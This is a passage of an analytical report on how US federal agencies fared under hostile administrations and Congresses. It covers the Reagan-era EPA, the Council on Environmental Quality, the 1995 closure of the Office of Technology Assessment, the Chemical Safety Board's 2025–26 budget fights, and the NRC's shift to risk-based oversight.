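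Gorsuch, who had just married and taken the name Burford, defended her record the next day at a press conference that The MacNeil/Lehrer Report carried in full in *Burford Resigns*. She said the agency had produced the first guidelines to control toxic discharges into the nation's waters, and she objected to "government by allegation". The EPA had produced guidelines, but a court had imposed a new timetable for them in August 1982, and by the end of that year the agency had issued final rules for 12 of the 28 industries it had to cover, short of its own goal of a majority. A later statement in the Reagan Library, apparently hers, concedes that not all the criticism of Superfund was "undeserved".

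Levitas said on the same programme that he had never asked for her resignation and that he thought the White House had made her a scapegoat for its own policy.

Reagan brought Ruckelshaus back. EPA Journal (1983) reported that the Senate confirmed him by 97 votes to none, and he took the oath on 18 May. By the end of the year, his predecessor and 21 other political appointees had left the agency. Reagan did not admit to changing course. He told reporters, in a transcript published by The American Presidency Project, that the attack on the agency was unwarranted, that his policies had always been "proenvironment", and that he was too old to change.

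### Why the attack stopped

A former EPA staff member, writing in The Conversation, credits Democratic majorities in Congress with saving the agency. They certainly mattered, since a Republican chairman would have been less likely to subpoena a Republican administration. Divided government also blocked the rewriting of the Clean Air Act. But every budget in the table above passed a Democratic House, and the cuts stopped only after the committees had found evidence of misconduct. The possible crimes brought down Gorsuch and her deputies, though Levitas regarded them as a distraction from his main question, which was why the programme wasn't working.

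The committees depended on help from inside the agency. Bill Drayton, who had run its planning and budget under Jimmy Carter, obtained the draft 1982 budget from worried staff and persuaded a New York Times reporter to write about it. He then led Save EPA, a group of nearly six hundred former employees, which passed leaked documents to congressional investigators. Hugh Kaufman, a career official who leaked papers on the California site, found that the agency had sent investigators to follow him.

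Staff may also have resisted in their ordinary work. Wood (1988), in *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements*, tested whether air pollution enforcement between 1977 and 1985 followed the wishes of elected officials. He used Box-Tiao models, which estimate the normal pattern in a series of figures and whether an event on a known date shifted it. He concluded that politicians have limited influence over an agency with ample resources and the will to use them, and that its output can even move in the direction opposite to what they want.

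Wikisum's *Principals, bureaucrats, and responsiveness in Clean Air enforcements*, a set of anonymous reading notes with a warning that they may be inaccurate, summarizes Wood's study of monthly enforcement figures. Enforcement jumped when Reagan took office, as if staff were hurrying to act while they could. It stayed high for several months and fell only when the 1982 budget took effect. After Gorsuch left the agency, it returned to its 1980 level and kept rising. If the notes are right, hostile managers did little to reduce clean-air enforcement until they also had a budget that Congress had approved. Yearly totals hide the early jump, which may be why earlier studies found agencies so obedient.

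Wood's finding covers only air pollution and is hard to reconcile with the 79 percent fall in civil cases across the agency, unless routine action against violators continued while lawsuits, which went through headquarters, fell sharply. In *Principal-Agent Models of Political Control of Bureaucracy* (Cook and Wood 1989), Brian Cook also challenged Wood's study design and statistical tests.

The contempt vote would have passed without the 55 Republicans who supported it, but their support made the affair hard to dismiss as a Democratic campaign. The Senate had a Republican majority with several members who favoured environmental regulation. One of them, Slade Gorton, was among the four legislators from both parties who requested the Congressional Budget Office's analysis. David Durenberger, a Republican senator from Minnesota, told Marketplace that Ruckelshaus's return put the train "back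 on a Republican track just as much as a Democratic track". When Reagan gave Gorsuch an advisory post in 1984, the House objected by 363 votes to 51, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Burford Appointment* (1984), so at least about 90 Republicans must have voted against Reagan.

The effect of public opinion is harder to judge. Polls showed growing concern after the leaked budget story of September 1981, and again after the discovery of dioxin, a highly toxic chemical, at Times Beach in Missouri in late 1982. Yet the cuts continued for more than a year after the first story. Public opinion probably did more to protect the laws than to protect the agency. *Are You Tough Enough?*, a scholarly chapter on the staff's resistance, argues that popular support for environmental protection kept Reagan from pursuing deregulation openly, so he disrupted enforcement and deprived the agency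 of resources instead. Once the scandal broke, public support also made that approach harder to continue.

The claim that business wanted a credible regulator rests on thinner evidence, chiefly Ruckelshaus's memory that large firms feared a backlash and pressed the White House to change course. This is plausible, since a company that spends heavily on pollution control loses out to competitors that don't, and so has reason to want rules that bind everyone. But Walter Barber, the acting administrator before Gorsuch, remembered industry representatives in 1981 "asking for everything imaginable" in the Clean Air Act draft. Perhaps firms changed their minds when they saw the reaction.

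The statutes protected the EPA's work less than one might expect in the first year, because they left the agency free to decide whom to prosecute. But they also set duties that environmental groups, the courts and Congress could enforce. The EPA had missed the Clean Water Act's deadlines in the 1970s, and environmental groups had sued, which led to the court timetable that Gorsuch's staff were following in 1982. The Clean Air Act stayed in force because Congress could not agree on a new version, as Reed (1985) noted in *Marking Time*, though the agency and the courts went on reshaping how it worked. Judges also limited some looser rules, such as those on tall smokestacks. They did not always side with the environmentalists, however, and in Chevron v. NRDC (1984) the Supreme Court upheld a rule from Gorsuch's time that gave factories more leeway. Levitas built his case on the Superfund statute,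 pointing to work that Congress had ordered and the agency was not doing.

### Congress writes more detailed laws

Congress responded by giving the next administrator less discretion. The hazardous waste amendments of 1984 gave the EPA a series of deadlines for setting treatment standards for wastes going into landfills. If the agency missed the last deadline, in May 1990, the law would automatically ban the remaining untreated wastes from land disposal. Lawyers called this provision a "hammer". It reversed the usual effect of delay, because an industry that depended on landfills now needed the EPA to finish its rules on time.

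Two laws followed in 1986. Amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act required standards for 83 contaminants within three years. A new Superfund law provided $8.5 billion over five years, up from $1.6 billion in the original law, and required a minimum number of clean-ups to start by fixed dates. Reagan signed all three acts.

Detailed laws make it harder for a hostile administrator to do nothing, but they have drawbacks. Ruckelshaus complained that Congress loaded the EPA with duties without funding them, then attacked its head for failing. In 1986 the agency had 12,892 employees, still fewer than in 1980, and three demanding new laws to carry out. Manheim (2023) goes further and blames the prescriptive style, which he traces to the Clean Air Act of 1970, for years of litigation, hostility from business and barriers to innovation. The 1984 hammer extended an old practice rooted in a mistrust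 that Ruckelshaus dates to the Vietnam War, and Gorsuch gave Congress a new reason to act on that mistrust.

### What did not recover

The EPA's staffing had fully recovered by the end of Reagan's presidency. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPA Staffing Fact Sheet* lists 14,442 staff in his last year, compared with 13,078 in 1980. The agency's budget recovered more slowly. In 1989 it was about 10 percent larger than in 1980, while consumer prices had risen by about half. Much of that gap reflects falling sewage grants, so it overstates the damage to the agency's own work.

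Research on long-term health effects may have suffered more. The 1984 budget request would have left funding for outside research in the four main programmes 48 percent below its 1981 level, after inflation. Thomasian and colleagues warned that such a cut could delay future standards.

Accounts of morale differ. Mike Cook, a career official, told Marketplace that colleagues who had worked sixty or more hours a week cut back to forty, and that the agency went from a couple of softball teams to nine. He thought the agency never recovered. Yet Sellers and colleagues found that people who joined from 1984 onwards remembered little sense of crisis. When Ruckelshaus visited the regional offices in 1983 and asked who had been there from the beginning, up to two thirds of the audience stood. The EPA had kept many of its experienced staff, which probably explains why it could resume work so quickly.

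Reagan's White House still constrained the agency's policy. Neither Ruckelshaus nor his successor, Lee Thomas, could persuade the White House to act more forcefully on acid rain. Presidents of both parties have kept some form of the cost-benefit review of major rules that Reagan introduced in 1981.

### The Council on Environmental Quality

The White House Council on Environmental Quality had a firmer legal basis than the EPA but fared much worse. Congress created it in the National Environmental Policy Act, which Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. The Council's three members advised the president and oversaw the environmental impact statements that federal agencies must write before major projects. Under Carter it had several dozen staff. Its statute remained in force under Reagan, but his administration let most of the staff go in 1981, and the Council worked with fewer than twenty people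 for the rest of the decade.

Several differences help explain this. Much of the EPA's work had deadlines that courts could enforce, whereas the Council's main duty was to give advice, and courts cannot make a president want advice. The EPA paid for sewage plants across the country and, by Ruckelshaus's count, answered to about fifty congressional committees, so many legislators had a stake in it. The Council gave out no comparable money. The group Save EPA alone had several times as many members as the Council had ever had employees.

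Some of the Council's function survived anyway, because its 1978 rules on impact statements bound other agencies. Those agencies and the courts kept applying the rules with little help from the Council.

Congress also had more to complain about in the EPA's case. A president can reasonably expect to choose his own advisers, and one who ignores an advisory council has not necessarily failed to carry out the law. But the law required Gorsuch's agency to clean up waste sites and prosecute polluters, and her critics could point to the sites and cases it had left alone.

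## Why did Congress close the Office of Technology Assessment when other targeted agencies survived?

Like the Council on Environmental Quality, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) gave advice that nobody had to take, but its client was Congress. In the 1960s legislators had to vote on missile defences, a supersonic airliner and the Moon programme, and they relied heavily on the executive branch for technical advice. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited* (Kunkle, 1995) traces the office to this reliance. Charles Mosher, a Republican who promoted the bill, told the House that executive agencies had Congress "constantly outmanned and outgunned". Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act in 1972, and the office began work in early 1974.

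The act put the office under a board of twelve legislators, six from each party and six from each chamber. The original bill let the president appoint four members. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, calculated that the president would control seven of the eleven seats, and the House agreed to fill the board with legislators instead. The board chose the director and approved each study. Almost all requests came from committee chairs, and the office required the agreement of the committee's senior minority member.

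The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* describes how the office ran its studies. A small team from several disciplines reviewed the evidence with help from outside experts and people with a stake in the result. Each study cost about half a million dollars and usually took 18 months to two years. The report set out policy options and their likely consequences without recommending any. In 1983, a committee asked whether polygraph tests work. The team found that the tests did better than chance in criminal investigations, though with significant error rates, and had no scientific validity for security screening of staff. In 1988, Congress strictly limited employers' use of them. In 1994, the office reviewed a plan to spend more than $1 billion on computers for the Social Security Administration. Congress used the office's options to save several hundred million dollars, more than ten years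 of its budget.

By 1995 the office cost about $22 million a year. The Congressional Research Service's 2020 history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, gives $21.3 million after Congress took back some of the money. Congress capped the permanent staff at 143, but other workers, probably contractors, brought the reported total close to 200. Over its lifetime the office produced about 750 publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as a few hundred full assessments.

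### The case for closing it

The new Republican majority wanted to cut Congress's own budget along with the rest of the government's. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee for Congress's budget, thought OTA had "good, solid professionals", but his main complaint was that it duplicated the work of other bodies. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, and the Congressional Research Service, which answers legislators' questions, both had scientists. Congress could also ask the National Academy of Sciences or pay a contractor.

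Opponents had made the same complaint before the office existed. In 1972 H.R. Gross, an Iowa Republican, asked why GAO couldn't just hire a few more people. The head of what became the Congressional Research Service had told Congress that either agency could do the job, and that "two agencies require more support than one". House Democrats voted 180 to 39 for the bill, but Republicans opposed it 79 to 76.

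OTA's defenders answered that the other bodies did different work. Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, argued that GAO employed auditors and accountants, that the Congressional Research Service was busy with members' requests, and that all the support agencies faced cuts or extra duties. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, later pointed out that the National Academies generally bring experts to a consensus on what Congress should do, but many members would rather see the options and choose for themselves.

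The second complaint was that the reports came too late. Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, said that OTA often finished its studies after Congress had written the law. OTA's director, Roger Herdman, admitted to the New York Times that this sometimes happened (Leary 1995, *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*), but added that his staff gave interim reports and testimony when committees asked. Walker had a point, but the office could not easily have fixed the problem, because much of the delay came from the thorough review that made the reports credible.

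The charge of bias had two main sources. In 1977 the office's first director, Emilio Daddario, abruptly resigned, and newspapers reported that Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's Democratic chairman, had pushed him out to install an aide. Both men denied it. A Republican member left the board, calling it a "one-man operation". The next director, Russell Peterson, ended board members' practice of placing their own people on the staff.

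The second source was missile defence. In 1984 the office published a background paper on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. A physicist had written it under contract, without the usual advisory panel, and concluded that the chance of success was too remote to base national policy on. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's quality controls in general but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the programme. The office's director, John Gibbons, asked three experts to review the paper, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage objected that the reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence. Two longer reports, in 1985 and 1988, were also pessimistic, and Democrats in Congress used the second to argue for scaling back the programme.

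The office was wrong, by its own standards, to publish such a contentious paper without a panel. The wider claim that it worked for the Democrats is harder to sustain, since its reports on deregulation annoyed them. Houghton (1995), the New York Republican who led the office's defence, recalls in his tribute *In Memoriam* that both sides cited its work in debates on the North American Free Trade Agreement. Even so, Democrats controlled the House throughout the office's existence, so every House committee chair who requested a study was a Democrat.

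Critics also said that the office served too few members. Houghton counted 30 to 60 committees and subcommittees that used it each year, a good part of Congress. But a member who neither chaired a committee nor sat on the office's board could not request work from it.

### The House votes to keep it

Packard's spending bill reached the House floor in June 1995 with no money for the office. The American Institute of Physics bulletin *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) describes what followed. Vic Fazio, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, proposed an amendment to save the office. He noted that the bill was already $26 million under its spending limit, more than the office's entire budget. Houghton offered a compromise that gave the office $15 million and moved it into the Congressional Research Service. Henry Hyde, a conservative Republican, supported this version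 because it cut 50 of the office's 190 jobs and a third of its budget but kept its function.

The House adopted Houghton's version by 228 votes to 201, then rejected the amended proposal by 214 to 213. Democrats protested that the Republican leaders had closed the vote while two Democrats were still trying to vote. Dick Armey, the majority leader, replied in the Congressional Record that the votes of the three members who missed it would have produced a tie, which also defeats an amendment. But he acknowledged that many Republicans who had backed Houghton felt that "their victory had been snatched from them". The leaders cancelled the result, and the next day the House voted 220 to 204 to fund the office. Democrats held just over 200 seats, so at least a dozen Republicans must have voted for it.

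The office still lost. Connie Mack, a Florida Republican who wanted to abolish it, chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for the bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee rejected the House plan, saying a merger would "substantially harm" the Congressional Research Service. (The Service's own history states that Houghton's plan failed in the House, but it also quotes the Senate report, which records that the House adopted it.) Packard had promised to "fight to shut it down in conference", and a conference committee of both chambers settled the final text. Each chamber could then only accept or reject the whole bill, which also paid for Congress's own operations, so members who wanted to keep a $15 million office no longer had a separate vote on it.

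The final act gave the office money only to shut down, and it closed on 29 September 1995. Most of its staff stayed to the end, trying to finish 60 to 65 reports that year, compared with about 50 in a normal year. Congress never repealed the 1972 statute, which still provides for a board, a director and subpoena power.

### What became of the work

Packard predicted that other bodies would do OTA's work if Congress needed it. GAO did not publish a technology assessment until 2002, when it ran a pilot study, with up to $500,000, on using fingerprints and similar identifiers at the border. By April 2020 it had published 16, fewer than one a year, whereas OTA had produced 20 to 30 reports a year in its mature years. Congress at first requested more studies from the National Academies, but its requests then fell back to their earlier level. In 1999 the Congressional Research Service broke up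 its main group of science analysts and spread them among its other divisions. Its managers thought this improved the analysis, but Peter Blair, who wrote a book on OTA, thought it weakened the Service's coverage of science policy.

So most of OTA's function lapsed for years. Someone who agreed with Packard could reply that Congress would have paid for the work if it had missed OTA, and it had several chances. In 2004 the House rejected an amendment to give GAO $30 million for a centre for technology assessment. In 2019 the House included $6 million to revive OTA in its 2020 spending bill, but the final act left the money out. Denmark and several other European countries, by contrast, had copied or adapted the office's approach.

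I don't find the reply fully convincing, because a legislature may not realize what it is missing when it never receives the analysis. The National Academy of Public Administration, which studied the question at Congress's request in 2019, found that committee staff had fallen by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015. That left fewer people to read such reports or ask for them. The study didn't evaluate reviving OTA, since Congress had spent two decades directing this work to GAO. Michael McCord, a member of the study panel, doubted that Congress would sustain an office it had "consistently" chosen not to restore.

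In 2019, on instructions from Congress, GAO set up a unit called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. It began with 49 staff and planned to grow to as many as 140, about the size of OTA's permanent staff. But the unit also audits federal science programmes and writes guides to good practice, so it spends only part of its time on technology assessment. Sceptics doubt that an organisation built around audits will develop the close relationships with legislators that OTA had. The unit has no statute of its own for technology assessment, only directions in the reports that accompany spending bills.

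The 1972 act that created OTA is still law, so in principle Congress could revive the office by funding it again. Congress did this for the Administrative Conference of the United States, an advisory body on government procedure that it had also defunded in 1995 and that restarted in 2009 with $1.5 million. No comparable majority has formed for OTA in both chambers, so the surviving act has been of little use so far.

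### Why a bipartisan board did not save it

OTA had a party-balanced board, and Lewis found in 2004 that agencies with party-balance rules last longer. But the board could only set policy for the office, while Packard's and Mack's subcommittees controlled the money. When the new Congress met in 1995, the House did not appoint its members to the board, so half the seats were empty in the year the office most needed support. Houghton would have been chairman.

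The board also gave the office few allies, because only 31 legislators served on it in the office's whole life. The rules that kept the office from being overwhelmed by requests and from taking sides also kept other legislators at a distance. Gibbons, who had become President Clinton's science adviser, told the New York Times, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Many of the members and new committee chairs who arrived with the Republican victory knew little about the office.

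Efforts to make the office more neutral may have made it more vulnerable. Peterson ended patronage, which made the office more credible but took away a personal reason for powerful senators to protect its budget. One of them had threatened to halve it if he did. Kunkle adds that after the missile defence dispute the office largely avoided contentious subjects and focused on answering committees' requests. This helped its reputation but made it look more like the research service that critics said could replace it.

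The case also fits poorly with Lewis's party measure. Because a Republican president signed the 1972 act, Clinton would count as the unfriendly president, even though his science adviser had run OTA for 14 years. The threat came from a change of majority in Congress, which had a fairly weak effect in Lewis's estimates. Most agencies have a president and a department to speak for them when Congress turns hostile, but OTA belonged to Congress alone.

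### The network explanation

Shockley (2012), in *Policy Networks and the U.S. Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four Federal Agencies*, offers a more general answer by comparing OTA with three other agencies that Congress tried to close in the 1980s or 1990s: the Interstate Commerce Commission, the Civil Aeronautics Board (which controlled airline fares and routes), and the National Endowment for the Arts (which gives grants to artists and arts organisations). Only the arts endowment survived.

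In his model, an agency's best protection is a policy network, meaning the institutions and organisations that deal regularly with the agency and with one another. When the network is active, these ties let its members generate political support quickly in a crisis. Shockley calls this resiliency, and presents it as a partial explanation of the four outcomes. The arts endowment fits the model well. Its grants go to organisations across the country that have a direct interest in its budget and can complain to their own representatives. (It was still badly hurt, since Congress cut its budget by about 40 percent for 1996.)

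OTA is a useful test of the model because it had a large network and still closed. It consulted up to 1,500 outside experts and stakeholders a year by Houghton's count, or perhaps 2,000 by The New Atlantis's, and officials from about a third of the world's countries visited it. But most of its advisers helped with one study and then returned to jobs that did not depend on the office. The number of ties therefore cannot explain why agencies survive. The model fits OTA only if we count just the people who would lose something when the agency closed and whom legislators would hear from.

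The closures of the two regulators are harder to explain. Railways, hauliers and their customers had dealt with the Interstate Commerce Commission for over a century, so it should have had one of the strongest networks in Washington. That network may have weakened after Congress loosened controls on railways and trucking in 1980, since firms then had less reason to care about the commission, but this would mean the loss of function came before the weak network. The same problem arises with the Civil Aeronautics Board, because the 1978 law that deregulated the airlines also scheduled the board's closure. The reform movement against price controls that DeMuth describes may be enough to explain both closures.

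Four cases cannot settle whether networks determined which agencies survived. Only the arts endowment survived, so any feature unique to it could explain the outcomes as well as its network does. For instance, it was the only one of the four that mainly gave out money. The reasoning may also be circular, because an agency's survival can make its network look strong in hindsight. A better test would measure the networks before the vote and include more survivors. Shockley notes that most federal agencies and programmes survived the 1995–96 Congress, as the US Geological Survey did.

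### The Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (the Chemical Safety Board) resembles OTA more closely than the arts endowment does. It is small and expert, it gives out no grants, and nobody has to follow its recommendations. When a chemical plant explodes or leaks, its investigators look for underlying causes, such as tired workers, postponed maintenance or poor communication. The EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration mainly look for broken rules.

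Congress authorised the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 because legislators thought existing agencies were not investigating major accidents adequately, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* (2026). The board began work only in 1998, according to its *Budget Request FY 2027*. It has since made more than 1,000 recommendations, and companies, trade associations and state regulators have adopted many of them. Others have had no effect. Processing Magazine's *CSB renews call for safety action after fatal Ohio resin plant explosion* reports that an Ohio company had ignored the board's letters since 2023, even after pleading guilty to criminal charges over the resin plant explosion.

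Donald Trump has proposed closing the board in all six of his regular budget requests since 2017. The White House argues that it duplicates the EPA and the workplace safety regulator, much the same argument Packard made about OTA. Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB and the 119th Congress* (2025) explains that because the board is established by statute, he has had to ask Congress to stop its funding.

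| | Office of Technology Assessment, 1995 | Chemical Safety Board, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $22 million | About $14 million |
| Staff | 143 permanent posts at most | Between 40 and 50 |
| Who proposed closure | Republican leaders in Congress | The president |
| Main argument | Other bodies do the same work | Other bodies do the same work |
| Result | Money only to close | $14 million for fiscal 2026 |

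The White House tried hardest to close the Chemical Safety Board in its fiscal 2026 proposal. Its budget office wanted the board's funding "permanently canceled" by 30 September 2026, The Spokesman-Review reported. Under the plan, the board would start winding down in the summer of 2025, before Congress had decided, according to AIHA's *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year* (2025). The House bill cut the board's funding to $8.2 million, but in July 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee voted 26 to 2 for a bill that kept it at $14.4 million, as Safety+Health's *Senate committee advances bill that would preserve Chemical Safety Board funding* reported. The two chambers settled on $14 million in a wider spending bill, which passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15. Trump signed it on 23 January 2026.

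Those majorities were for a bill that funded several departments, so they don't measure support for the board. The Senate committee's choice of figure is better evidence, because the committee rejected both the president's request and the House's cut. The board's most active supporters outside Congress were people who use its findings. The National Society of Professional Engineers counted nearly 850 messages from engineers to members of Congress, and former board members and safety professionals also spoke in the board's favor. That is a small campaign by Washington standards, and it is unknown whether it changed any votes.

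The next round showed how an accident can strengthen support for an agency. On 26 May 2026 a tank at a pulp and paper mill in Longview, Washington, collapsed and killed 11 people. The board opened an investigation within a day. The House Appropriations Committee was about to consider another proposal to cut the board's budget to $8.2 million, as Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board* reported. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, a committee member and the Democrat who represents Longview, promised to fight for the board's budget. The committee approved $14 million instead, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026). The timing suggests that the accident helped, though the full Congress had rejected the same cut that January, before the accident.

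Accidents give legislators a local reason to value the board, and OTA never gave them one. The board has investigated eight incidents in West Virginia alone since 2008. A member whose district has chemical plants can imagine needing it, and voters can see its investigators arrive. OTA's greatest successes were better laws and cheaper computer systems, which few voters would have connected with the office.

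The two agencies also faced different kinds of opponents, which weakens the comparison. The Chemical Safety Board's main opponent was a president who needed Congress's agreement, and appropriators in at least one chamber did not give it. OTA's opponents chaired the subcommittees that wrote its budget in both chambers. OTA might have survived with the same few supporters under a different Senate subcommittee chairman, and the Chemical Safety Board might not survive if the Senate's appropriators turned against it. The safest conclusion is that a constituency helps an agency most when it includes someone who controls the agency's budget.

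In late 2026 the board was still publishing findings the administration might not welcome. Earlier in the year it had warned that the administration's plan to loosen chemical safety rules would be "a significant step backwards". In August its investigators reported that an inspection had found thinning in the wall of the Longview tank months before it failed. But the board's funding for fiscal 2027 was not settled. National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) describes a stopgap law that funds federal agencies until 11 December 2026, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing its fiscal 2027 bills in mid-November.

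The board's budget has been flat since 2023, so inflation has reduced its value. Gluesenkamp Perez also said in May that three of the board's seats were vacant. Congress can keep paying for the investigators, but only the president can nominate people to fill those seats.

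## What happens to a nuclear regulator when governments alternate between tightening and loosening?

The Chemical Safety Board can only make recommendations, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a power station to shut down. Its five commissioners and their staff license civilian reactors, inspect them and fine operators who break the rules, so the industry and its critics both care how strict it is. Since 1975, presidents and Congress have pushed it to be stricter at some times and more lenient at others. In 1998 a Senate subcommittee proposed eliminating about a quarter of its staff. The NRC changed how it judged reactors, lost far fewer staff than the subcommittee proposed, and kept its legal powers.

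### Congress splits the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the US nuclear programme after the Second World War. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear energy to private business and told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to keep it safe. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders et al., 2026), a history from a group that promotes energy innovation, describes how these duties clashed over Fermi 1, a reactor planned near Detroit. In 1956 the AEC's chairman told Congress that he had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking, although the AEC had not finished its safety review. The AEC then granted a construction permit even though its expert advisers thought they had too little information to call the reactor safe. A cooling fault later melted 2 of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies, without releasing radiation.

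The AEC had a powerful ally in Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had authority over all nuclear legislation and oversight, according to EBSCO. Critics therefore had few other places in Congress to take a complaint, and many worked outside it. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), an academic account of how the alliance behind nuclear power broke up, describes consumer advocates who challenged utilities before state commissions, and local politicians who built careers on opposing nearby plants.

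The AEC was also falling behind. Its licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold in the 1960s while its staff grew by half, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 in 1970. Utilities wanted faster decisions and critics wanted stricter ones. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC, gave its research and promotional work to a new energy agency, and gave safety regulation to the NRC.

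Much of the old organisation carried over from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Four of the first five NRC commissioners had AEC experience, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. The main change was the mandate. According to the NRC's official history, the new agency was less likely to let the wish to develop nuclear power override its safety judgments.

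### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The instruments were unclear, and the operators cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted. Very little radiation got out, but about 144,000 people left the area over five days. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, which accused the NRC of concentrating on licensing at the expense of safety.

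The NRC added requirements for operator training, control rooms and evacuation plans. It stationed at least two resident inspectors at every site and set up an office to study operating data, because nobody had circulated information about similar malfunctions at other plants. In 1987 it issued eight times as many fines as in 1978. Reagan was president for much of that period, and his appointees had cut enforcement at the EPA.

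In the same decade the NRC made licensing easier. States could hold up a plant by refusing to help with its evacuation plan, as New York did with the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which never went into commercial service. In 1988 the NRC adopted a rule under which it assumed states would cooperate in a real emergency, and on that basis it licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire over the objections of neighbouring Massachusetts. It also created a combined licence to replace the separate permits for building and running a reactor.

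Operators resented the new oversight, especially the NRC's periodic plant ratings, which depended heavily on inspectors' judgment. In 1994 the consulting firm Towers Perrin found that the official rules kept plants safe but that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. About 41 percent of the plant employees it surveyed reported retribution for refusing those extra demands. The utilities paid for the study, but the NRC's own inspector general found in 1995 that inspectors lacked a clear idea of how to focus on the most important safety issues.

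Other critics thought the NRC was too soft. The watchdog group POGO counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had not yet made. In 1996 Time ran a cover story on the Millstone plant in Connecticut, whose refuelling practices had breached its licence, and the NRC responded by enforcing every rule strictly. A year later the inspector general criticised it for doing so, while the General Accounting Office criticised it for letting operators leave safety problems uncorrected.

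### The budget threat of 1998

The threat to the NRC came from Pete Domenici, a New Mexico Republican who supported nuclear power, later wrote a book on its promise, and chaired the Senate subcommittee that wrote the agency's budget. Longstreth and colleagues report that he threatened to cut the budget by a third unless the NRC based its regulation on risk and results. They place the threat at a Senate hearing in July, but it began earlier. The NRC's *Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1998) shows its chairman, Shirley Jackson, already protesting on 3 June about a proposal due before the Senate Appropriations Committee the next day.

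Jackson said the proposal would eliminate more than 700 of the NRC's 2,934 staff. More than 500 of them would come from the oversight of power plants, which would lose nearly 40 percent of its people. (The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes a Republican plan to cut almost half the staff, but Jackson's figures come to about a quarter.)

The subcommittee's draft report compared the NRC's resources for reactor oversight with those of France and Japan combined. Jackson replied that France had one national utility and three standard designs, while the United States had more than 40 utilities and about 80 designs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations for FY2000*, the appropriators also thought that the NRC's regional offices were inconsistent, that the agency interfered with plant management, and that many of its reviews were outdated.

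The July hearing was before a different committee, the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, whose *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Oversight* (1999) gives the opening statements. James Inhofe, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the hearing, described a licence transfer between two subsidiaries of one company that took four and a half years, and a firm that spent seven years and $30 million trying to license a uranium enrichment plant before giving up. Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, said people in his state had instead feared that the NRC was too lenient, and he praised Jackson's tough review of Millstone.

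By then the threatened cut had shrunk. The Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations for FY1999* shows that Congress gave the NRC $465.0 million, down less than 2 percent from $472.8 million the year before. The NRC still had to shed posts because it had asked for more money. In a letter of 29 July that the NRC (1998) made public, Jackson told Domenici that the Senate's version would eliminate about 170 posts, or 6 percent, by the end of fiscal 2000. Without asking him to reverse the cut, she listed what the NRC was already cutting, including reactor inspections and some safety research, and called the spending bills a "catalyst" for a new approach to regulation.

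The industry wanted less intrusive regulation, but its plants could not run without NRC licences, which probably helps explain why the deeper cut failed. Two utilities had just applied to renew their reactor licences. House appropriators wanted such reviews finished within two years, and the NRC was planning on about three. Losing a quarter of its staff would have made the wait longer.

### How the NRC changed its oversight

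In July 1998 the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, proposed a replacement for the NRC's periodic ratings, according to *Near Death*, a set of slides by Wellock, the NRC's historian. The NRC suspended the ratings that October. After consulting the industry and testing the idea at eight reactors, it introduced the Reactor Oversight Process in 2000.

The new process ties the NRC's response to estimated danger. Operators report a set of measurements, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and inspectors report the faults they find. For many faults the NRC estimates how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, then gives it a colour:

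| Added chance of core damage per year | Colour |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Green |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | White |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Yellow |
| More than 1 in 10,000 | Red |

A fault that adds three chances in ten million is rated green, and the operator corrects it through its own programme. One that adds three in a million is rated white and brings extra inspection. As a plant receives more serious ratings, inspections increase and more senior officials become involved.

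These estimates come from probabilistic risk assessment, which traces the combinations of equipment failure and human error that could cause an accident and estimates how likely each is. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the first full-scale study, which the NRC published in 1975. The NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, because critics thought it made reactors look safer than the data justified. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later, and analysts afterward found that the study had pointed to that kind of risk. In the 1990s the NRC wrote risk assessment into a maintenance rule, a policy statement and its strategic plan.

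Jackson could therefore truthfully tell Domenici that the NRC was already working on what he wanted. Domenici's threat seems to have made the NRC finish in two years a reform it had been working toward for more than twenty. An agency that had not already been preparing an alternative could hardly have responded so fast.

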